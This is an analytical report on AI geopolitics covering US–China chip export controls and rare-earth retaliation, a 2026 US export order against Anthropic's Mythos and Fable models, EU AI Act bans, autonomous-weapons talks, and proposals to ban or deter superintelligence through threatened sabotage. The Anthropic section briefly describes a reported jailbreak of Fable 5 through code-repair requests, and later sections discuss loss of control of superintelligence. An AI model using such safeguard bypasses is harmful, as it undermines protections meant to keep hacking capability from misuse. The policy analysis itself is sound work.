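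The main precedent for denial is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and its allies set it up in Paris in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It later covered China, at first under stricter rules than those for the Soviet bloc. Japan and most NATO members belonged. Without a treaty, members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear items and civilian goods with military uses, and each enforced the lists under its own law. Selling a listed item required an exception, which any member could block.

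The allies often disagreed about trade. Britain dropped the stricter rules for China in 1957. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. European governments told the firms to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions within months.

Companies also cheated. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controls for cutting large propellers. American officials blamed the sale for making Soviet submarines quieter, though the Soviet navy had already been working on quieting them and had learned a good deal from spies.

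The Soviet Union stayed well behind in computing throughout the Cold War. CoCom's export controls probably contributed, but the planned economy was also bad at producing new electronics, so it is hard to say how much of the gap the controls caused. The members ended CoCom in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and does not let members veto each other's exports. When the United States decided to restrict chip exports to China, it therefore no longer had a group that could impose a common rule.

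### Chips, rare earths and tariffs

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and restricted sales of equipment for making advanced chips. It acted alone at first, then persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to limit their own equipment sales in 2023. Nvidia responded to the first rules by designing slower chips for China that fell just under the limits. The department restricted those a year later, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20.

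This was denial, and Washington asked for nothing in return. China built up its own controls over the next two years. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium. In December 2024, a day after the Biden administration widened the chip restrictions, China banned sales to the United States of both metals and of antimony, which armies use in ammunition.

In April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country. The Standard's *Trump's new tariffs aim to prise global trade from China's grip* notes that only China retaliated with full force. Within about a week the new American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145 percent and China's tariffs on American goods 125 percent, enough to stop much of the trade between the two countries. China also began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. By May some car factories abroad were running out of rare-earth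 magnets, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week.

The United States and China agreed to cut the tariffs in May, then quarrelled over how quickly China was issuing rare earth export licences. Washington restricted exports of chip-design software and aircraft parts, then lifted the restrictions in the summer once rare earth shipments resumed. It had also blocked sales of the H20 chip in April, but allowed some in August. American officials had thus begun to trade export controls for Chinese concessions, which their predecessors had said they would not do.

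A second round began late that September, when the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October China announced much wider rare-earth controls, which would have applied even to foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff from 1 November.

Both sides pulled back before that date. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended the October controls and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for about a year, and promised to buy American soybeans. The United States suspended the new blacklist rule and lowered some tariffs. China's April licensing rules for rare earths and the American controls on the best chips stayed in force.

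China arguably came out ahead. The Straits Times reports that China's mineral controls helped press Washington to back down. China had shown that it could stop factories in other countries within weeks, whereas a shortage of AI chips takes much longer to cause harm.

### The truce since Busan

In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia*, a Romanian report on Nvidia's filings, says that the United States has allowed small shipments to designated Chinese customers since February 2026. These shipments brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July. Beijing had already discouraged Chinese firms from buying the H20, which also weakened any threat to cut them off.

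The American tariff threat lost its legal basis early in 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs of April 2025. The administration turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act, which is easier to defend in court but requires an investigation first, so a president can't use it to double a tariff overnight.

The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but on 23 September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an extension to 10 January 2027, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He said China was buying the promised soybeans but not enough other farm goods. Xi was in Washington that week for a summit at which the two governments also discussed a channel for reporting AI incidents. On 9 November China extended its pause on the wider rare-earth controls to match, according to Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*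 (2026).

A week later the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, so no chip had to enter China. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't escape the rule by splitting its chips among several buildings. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where officials think chips are most likely to be diverted.

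On 17 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures if the United States enforced its rule on AI chips. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. On 24 November, instead of retaliating, China extended the pause on its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes the Chinese academic Zhao Minghao as saying that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" if the next American move on chips goes further.

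The next day the United States proposed a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, a rate that stays within the truce, and said it could rise to 40 percent if talks broke down. Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat* notes that the United States hasn't said what would trigger the increase. A vague threat may make China more careful in general, but it is harder to obey than a clear one.

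In early December 2026 the truce was holding, and Trump was due to host Xi at a Group of 20 summit in Miami later that month. Several deadlines were close together:

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Next date |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff truce and pause on China's wider rare-earth controls | In force | Both end 10 January |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | Suspended | Suspension ends 27 January |
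| New US tariffs on Chinese goods | Proposed | Hearings start 25 January |
| US rule on overseas data centres | In force | Some existing operators need permission by 17 February |

Most of the pauses end automatically. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes the China specialist Bonnie Glaser, who stresses that Beijing has suspended the restrictions, not abolished them. If nobody acts by the deadline, the restrictions return without either leader having to make a hostile decision in public. This is a mild version of Schelling's device, since the danger grows by itself unless both sides act to stop it. But here the two governments can postpone the deadline whenever they like, and they have done so twice in one month.

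### Does denial work?

China's demand for foreign chips is good evidence that Chinese chips have not been adequate substitutes. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign computing power makes up 24 percent of China's AI computing resources and smuggled Nvidia chips another 22 percent. These figures also show how badly the controls leaked. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

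The November 2026 rule targets the largest leak, rented computing power, which the Institute for Progress had expected to supply nearly a third of China's total by the end of 2027. The rule already seems to be affecting Chinese developers. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that a new Zhipu model, due in November, may not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with another developer, Moonshot, said that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all access to foreign data centres. Moonshot has also dropped a $150 million deal to lease capacity in Indonesia, according to a report cited by Korea JoongAng Daily.

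The chip rule may not have caused the Zhipu delay. News of the delay came a week after the rule took effect, and a model due that month had probably finished most of its heavy training by then. American companies were also cutting off Chinese developers' access to the output of American models, which the developers had allegedly used to train their own. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that losing this access would hurt some Chinese labs sooner than the chip rule would, and that the limits on computing power would matter more for the next generation of large models.

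Opponents of denial argue that it creates the competitor it is meant to prevent. In 2023, less than a year after the first controls, Huawei sold a phone with an advanced chip made in China. DeepSeek gained worldwide attention with a model it trained on chips that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy the 2022 rules. Zhipu and DeepSeek now work with Huawei to train models on its Ascend processors. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that the United States gains more by selling to China.

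But China was trying to make its own chips well before 2022. It set up a large state fund for the industry in 2014, and American sanctions on Huawei in 2019 and 2020 gave it another reason. The controls on AI chips can therefore explain only part of the effort. They also gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, but the controls on equipment made it harder for Huawei's suppliers to produce good chips in large numbers.

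Both sides may well be right, over different periods. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but expects China to become less vulnerable to being cut off later. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Much of the argument over chip controls is about how soon AI will matter most. If a government thinks the next few years will settle the contest, a delay of a year or two is worth a great deal, even if it strengthens Huawei afterwards. The same policy looks much worse if the contest will last for decades.

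How strictly the new rule is enforced will also matter. The historian Chris Miller called the rule a big shift even with "half-hearted enforcement". According to Korea JoongAng Daily, Nvidia's distributors have reportedly gone further than the law requires by refusing to supply any firm that rents even a little computing power to Chinese companies.

In 2010 China withheld rare earths from Japan during a dispute over a fishing boat. Japan paid for a new supply from Lynas, an Australian company, and over the following decade cut China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent, but it still depended on China.

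### How the economic kind differs

Military brinkmanship works through a small chance of an enormous disaster, while economic brinkmanship mostly works through moderate losses that both sides are certain to suffer. A trade war is more like a strike, in which each side loses money every day and hopes the other will run out first. Governments can learn from the early losses and reverse a trade war, which they cannot do with a nuclear war. In April 2025 the United States and China went most of the way to cutting off trade, then reversed course in about a month.

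This makes economic threats more believable and easier to use. A government can impose a licence rule, see what happens and lift it within days. This may be why the two governments made more hostile moves in 2025 than they would have dared to make with armed forces.

Economic threats also lose force with use. A nuclear arsenal is no less frightening after ten crises, but each time a government cuts off supplies, its customers have more reason to find another source. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* reports research finding that American firms hit by the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 became 82 percent more likely to drop a Chinese supplier, and took three years on average to find a new one elsewhere in Asia. Firms that have gone through that search often stay with the new supplier, because a truce gives them little reason to go back. A government that controls a chokepoint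 therefore does best by making threats often enough to be believed, but not so often that its customers prepare for a cutoff.

Private companies carry out economic threats and suffer most of the damage. They can evade a control, overcomply with it or lobby against it. Governments may also give them contradictory orders. In April 2026 China gave itself the power to act against firms that help enforce foreign measures it considers improper, possibly including American export controls. Khaama Press' *US warns firms on China risks as South Asia watches* reports that the US government has warned companies that executives and even their families could face criminal charges or bans on leaving China.

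In both military and trade contests, danger can come from people whom leaders don't fully control, such as an anti-aircraft crew during the Cuban missile crisis or government agencies with their own priorities in a trade dispute. The Commerce Department announced its data-centre rule only days before Trump met Xi. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing understood that American agencies had "different practices" and was being patient. If Beijing had taken the rule as a deliberate insult from the president, the truce might have ended that week.

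Economic pressure can also lead to military action. In the summer of 1941, the United States tried to stop Japan's expansion in Asia by freezing its assets and cutting off American oil, which made up about 80 percent of its supply. Japan had no other large supplier and its navy had fuel for perhaps two years, so the country's leaders thought they had to give in or fight while they still could. They attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

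China isn't in that position over chips, because it can make some itself and its economy can keep running without the rest. That would change if its leaders came to believe that the best chips would decide which country dominates the other. They would then find yielding intolerable, and might think it too slow to wait for domestic factories to catch up. Most of those chips come from Taiwan, which China claims, so a dispute over export licences could become part of a far more dangerous dispute over Taiwan itself.

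## How have governments restricted AI so far?

Governments have mostly used milder measures to restrict AI: bans on particular uses, export controls on chips, pressure on a domestic developer, and talks that have not yet led to a treaty. The most severe measure came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two models made by Anthropic, an American company. Anthropic then switched them off for everyone.

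### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic had warned in the spring that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, and held it back from wide release. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. It gave a limited group of users Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards removed.

On 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter. Its main demand, quoted in News Times (2026), was that the company obtain a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer" of either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. That covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*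 (2026). Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones at short notice, so the order cut off both.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. A reported way of "jailbreaking" Fable 5, or getting around its safeguards, prompted the letter. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to take it seriously. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export controls, later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call.

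Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that the supposed bypass amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. According to the company, a demonstration had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic added that no developer can yet make a model immune to every jailbreak, so recalling models over one narrow case would halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. More than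 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

Two weeks later Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when he withdrew the whole order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also caught some ordinary coding and debugging requests, which the company passed to an older model, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Fox Business, 2026). The fix suggests that the bypass was real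 but doesn't show that it was dangerous.

Whatever its original purpose, the order ended up working as compellence. The government stopped the sale of two current models and obtained promises about future ones, and Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Earlier that month, President Trump had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company take part. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread, according to S&P Global (2026). OpenAI had already restricted its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. The scheme is still formally voluntary, but developers now have good reason to think that they may face similar controls if they stay out of it.

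### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this provision. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by private letter. Kessler said such letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

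Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), found the order novel in almost every respect. The second power concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet Lutnick applied it to every foreigner. A more serious problem is that Fable 5 users never receive the model. They send questions to a distant computer and get answers back. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export. Congress was also considering extending export controls to remote access, a bill that would be unnecessary if the law already covered it.

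The government's best reply is probably that a rival could copy a model through distillation, by sending it an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. If this works, access gradually gives away the technology itself. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reply is weak. A patient person can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the machine-readable version, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should make access an export for AI but not for other software.

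An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. It therefore remains unsettled whether the department has the power to issue a similar order for the next model.

### The encryption precedent

The United States had tried to restrict software exports before. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who pointed out that attempts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s had generally failed.

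Until 1996 American law classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could easily get permission to export mass-market products only if the secret keys were short, typically 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a strong version to Americans and a weak one to everybody else. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, and in 1995 a French student took eight days to find one by trying them on borrowed computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys that Americans could use in the United States would have taken him about 300 trillion trillion (2⁸⁸) times as long.

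Strong encryption had already spread abroad, which undermined the US export controls. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and other people soon spread it abroad over the internet. The federal government investigated him for three years before dropping the case. His supporters published the program's source code as a book, because the rules did not cover printed matter, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer. Foreign companies also sold strong encryption products. American firms complained that the controls lost them customers and achieved nothing, and a federal judge ruled that source code was protected speech. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the controls.

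U.S. export limits on encryption were of some use to intelligence agencies. For most of the 1990s, foreigners who bought ordinary American products got encryption that a government could break. But in 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, which let attackers read traffic that users thought was secure.

Fable 5 was much easier to stop than PGP because it runs on computers that Anthropic and its partners control, so users had no copy to distribute. Models are more like PGP when their developers publish the weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run them. Several leading Chinese developers publish theirs, and no government can recall the copies. The June order therefore shows what the United States can do to an American company with a closed model. It is weak evidence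 of what a government can do about models that people have already downloaded, and weaker evidence still of what it can do about a foreign government's own models.

The comparison also depends on substitutes. If Anthropic was right that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, foreign users could replace most of what they lost, and Anthropic lost their business. The order also gave foreigners a reason to want their own suppliers. Sobhan reports that European lawmakers called the American power to cut off a model a "kill switch" and cited it as a reason for Europe to build up its own AI.

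### The Pentagon calls Anthropic a risk

Some observers saw the export order as a second round of punishment for Anthropic. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to accept contracts allowing it to use their models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic asked for two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its models. In early March the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". Kahn explains that this required the armed forces to stop using Anthropic's models and prohibited defence contractors from using them in government work.

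The Pentagon argued that the law and the elected government decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that a supplier should have no veto. It said it had no interest in unlawful surveillance, and that commanders can't depend on a company that may object during an operation. Anthropic answered that current models are not reliable enough to choose targets without a human, and that the law on surveillance was written before AI could assemble a picture of someone's life from scattered data. If the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms, it could buy from a competitor. The designation went much further than changing suppliers, and Anthropic said the government had previously reserved it for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

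Anthropic sued, claiming that the government was retaliating against it for its opinions and misusing a law meant to prevent sabotage. In late March a federal judge in San Francisco suspended the measures challenged in her court, finding that they were probably unlawful. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a similar designation under a second law while it considered the case.

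In March the US government punished Anthropic for limiting what the armed forces could do with its models, in order to make it loosen those limits. In June it punished the company again, this time for not restricting foreigners' use enough. Dean Ball, who had briefly advised the Trump administration on AI, said he couldn't tell whether the June order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". The evidence that the order targeted Anthropic in particular is circumstantial, and a similar request to OpenAI counts somewhat against it. A state has far more power over developers on its own soil than over those in a rival state, because it can cancel contracts, frighten off customers and demand licences without threatening force.

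### Uses that Europe has banned

The European Union has gone furthest in banning uses of AI through ordinary law. Its AI Act prohibits certain uses, most of them since February 2025, but does not ban any model for being too capable. Nobody may use AI to manipulate people in ways likely to cause them serious harm, to exploit the weaknesses of children or disabled people, or to score citizens' general behaviour so that they suffer unrelated or disproportionate treatment. The police may not use personality or profiling alone to predict that a person will commit a crime. Companies may not build face-recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet, and employers and schools may not use AI to read emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act also forbids sorting people by biometric data to infer their race, religion, politics or sexual orientation.

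The ban on live face recognition by police in public places has the most exceptions. Officers may still use the technology, usually with a judge's approval, to look for kidnap victims, prevent an imminent attack or find suspects in serious crimes listed in the law. A company that violates any of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

An EU amendment bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). At the start of 2026, users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had caused an outcry by making such images in large numbers.

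The EU's AI Act defines its bans by purpose, as Scharre and Lamberth advise for weapons. The bans are also relatively easy to accept, because few European companies depended on the uses they forbid. The Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't restrict the uses that worry rival states most.

### Autonomous weapons

States have discussed those military uses in Geneva since 2014. Campaigners and most diplomats use "autonomous weapon" to mean a weapon that, once a person activates it, uses sensor data to select and attack targets. That person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that many drones don't fit this definition, because a remote operator chooses the target, and that some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

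The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty to which states added the ban on blinding lasers. According to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), the convention's group of government experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report listed elements of a possible agreement but did not specify whether the agreement should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed opening negotiations on a binding treaty at the convention's review conference, which met from 16 to 20 November.

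The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. Instead, after a last session that ran into the early hours of 21 November, the conference gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. The experts may also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Guterres's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, nevertheless called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding text was still possible.

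About 100 states favoured binding rules on autonomous weapons within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, citing Reuters. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any of the three could have blocked the rules alone. Russia seems to have done the most to delay the talks. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) relays a Guardian report that Russia dragged out the proceedings to resist stronger limits. The same article lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, even though it is fighting a war in which both sides depend on drones.

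Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere, as campaigners against landmines did in the 1990s. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution that the Red Cross read as a call for negotiations. But a treaty negotiated outside the convention would probably begin without the United States, Russia and Israel. Autonomous weapons also seem more like the bomber in the 1930s than like landmines, because several powers expect them to matter a great deal in the next war, and some have reportedly begun to use them. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September for a new command devoted to autonomous warfare.

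A narrower ban might work better than one on all autonomous weapons. The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can predict, and only to restrict the rest. A ban on weapons that target people would draw a clearer line than a ban on all autonomous weapons, but an enemy would still find it hard to tell from a wrecked drone whether a human had approved the strike.

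### Calls to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

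Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion that states could enforce such a ban. Training a leading model takes advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centres large enough for satellites to see. Members of an agreement could respond to an outsider's attempt with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence. Another draft treaty would go further and permit force. Miotti concedes that states may not always be able to enforce a ban, because better algorithms and smaller chips could let a developer build superintelligence in places that are much harder to watch. He therefore argues for acting soon. However, his argument shows only that states can detect large computing projects, not that inspectors could tell a forbidden project from a permitted one.

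In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the first detailed American bill to ban superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill would make the ban permanent and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Offenders could spend up to 20 years in prison, and a court could dissolve a guilty company. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls to keep other countries from building superintelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

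The bill's definitions are broad. MeriTalk quotes a summary that covers systems able to "match or exceed" human performance across many tasks, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI than to superintelligence. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 passed that mark in 2023. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure, but only to decide which developers owe extra safety duties. An inspector can measure computing before training starts, whereas nobody can test whether a system is superintelligent until it has been built. But as developers learn to get more from the same amount of computing, the limit may miss the danger, much as the 400-gram rule for bullets did.

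Landes reports that the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. Later that month Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, and wrote that it "can't wait until 2027". VOA reports that she was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about the danger of losing control of the technology. Both bills were still in committee. Even a Democratic Congress would probably need a two-thirds vote in each house to enact either, because Trump is very unlikely to sign it.

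Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence". The United States had already rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies when China's leader, Xi Jinping, promoted a world AI organisation in 2025, according to Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). But Trump does not seem to oppose every kind of limit. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him saying after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He appears to prefer limits that he can agree directly with Xi and that do not reduce the American lead.

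### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in California in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva the following May. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Their suspicion was understandable, since the United States was restricting chip exports to China at the time.

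In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House put this in writing, and China's official summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The two governments made parallel statements, without inspections or penalties. The commitment was also easy to make, because neither leader had an obvious wish to let a machine make that decision.

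The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Mythos appeared in the spring of 2026. At a summit in Washington that September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. China's published account includes both agreements, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that the two countries still hadn't settled the practical details of the channel when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

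The next day, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told an American television channel that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes. VOA did not find this agreement in any written statement from the meeting. China's state news agency, in a passage quoted by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

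| Meeting | What the leaders are said to have agreed | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, in writing |
| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents and a dialogue in November | Both governments, in writing |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions made by AI | Bessent, in an interview |
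| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Some "joint guardrails" | Trump, at a press conference |

Bessent also gave two versions of the Shenzhen agreement in one interview. The first covered "any military decisions". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, quotes the second, in which the two sides agreed that "no major military operation" should start without a human. The narrower version would allow a drone to pick its own targets once a general had ordered the offensive. It would also be consistent with American diplomats' opposition in Geneva that same week to a binding treaty on such weapons.

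## Could threats of sabotage stop a race to superintelligence?

Threats of sabotage could probably slow a race to superintelligence, but even their advocates accept that a determined state might race anyway. The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran a data company before becoming Meta's chief AI officer. In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, published a rival proposal, a draft treaty that would ban superintelligence and let any member use force as a last resort to uphold the ban.

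### Why states would threaten each other's AI projects

The argument for MAIM runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could invent new weapons so fast that it could dominate its rivals, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear forces.
2. A state that lost control of a superintelligence would endanger its rivals as well as itself.
3. Rivals therefore have reason to stop such a project whether or not they expect its owner to stay in control.
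4. The project would be easy to disrupt, because it would need huge data centres and scarce chips.
5. Rivals will therefore threaten to disrupt it, and each state, expecting this, will hold back.

Governments don't have to agree on why superintelligence is dangerous for threats of sabotage to work. A government that dismisses loss of control as science fiction may still fear domination by a rival, and an ally of the leading state may fear an accident even if it doesn't fear domination.

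The first premise describes a commitment problem. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Hendrycks and Khoja expect dominance to come through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. If that made research many times faster, a lead of a few months could become too large to close.

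Critics doubt that any state would get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China is only about six months behind the United States and think it could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. They add that nuclear powers could probably protect enough of their weapons to strike back. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that very advanced AI might give its owner dominance over a rival with today's systems but not over a rival one step behind.

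If the critics are right, states have less to fear from a rival's project. But a government that mistakenly believes a rival will soon dominate would have just as much motive for sabotage as if it were right. It is harder to say whether governments will believe this firmly enough to risk a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. That is a good reason to expect espionage, but preparing a cyberattack commits a government to much less than bombing a data centre would.

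### From espionage to air strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder. A state would begin by spying on a rival's project. It could then sabotage the project covertly, attack it openly with cyberweapons, or physically strike its data centres and power supplies. The last step is to attack targets unrelated to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar ladder that also includes attacks on the supply of chips. Starting with the mildest step gives the rival a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether anything stronger is needed.

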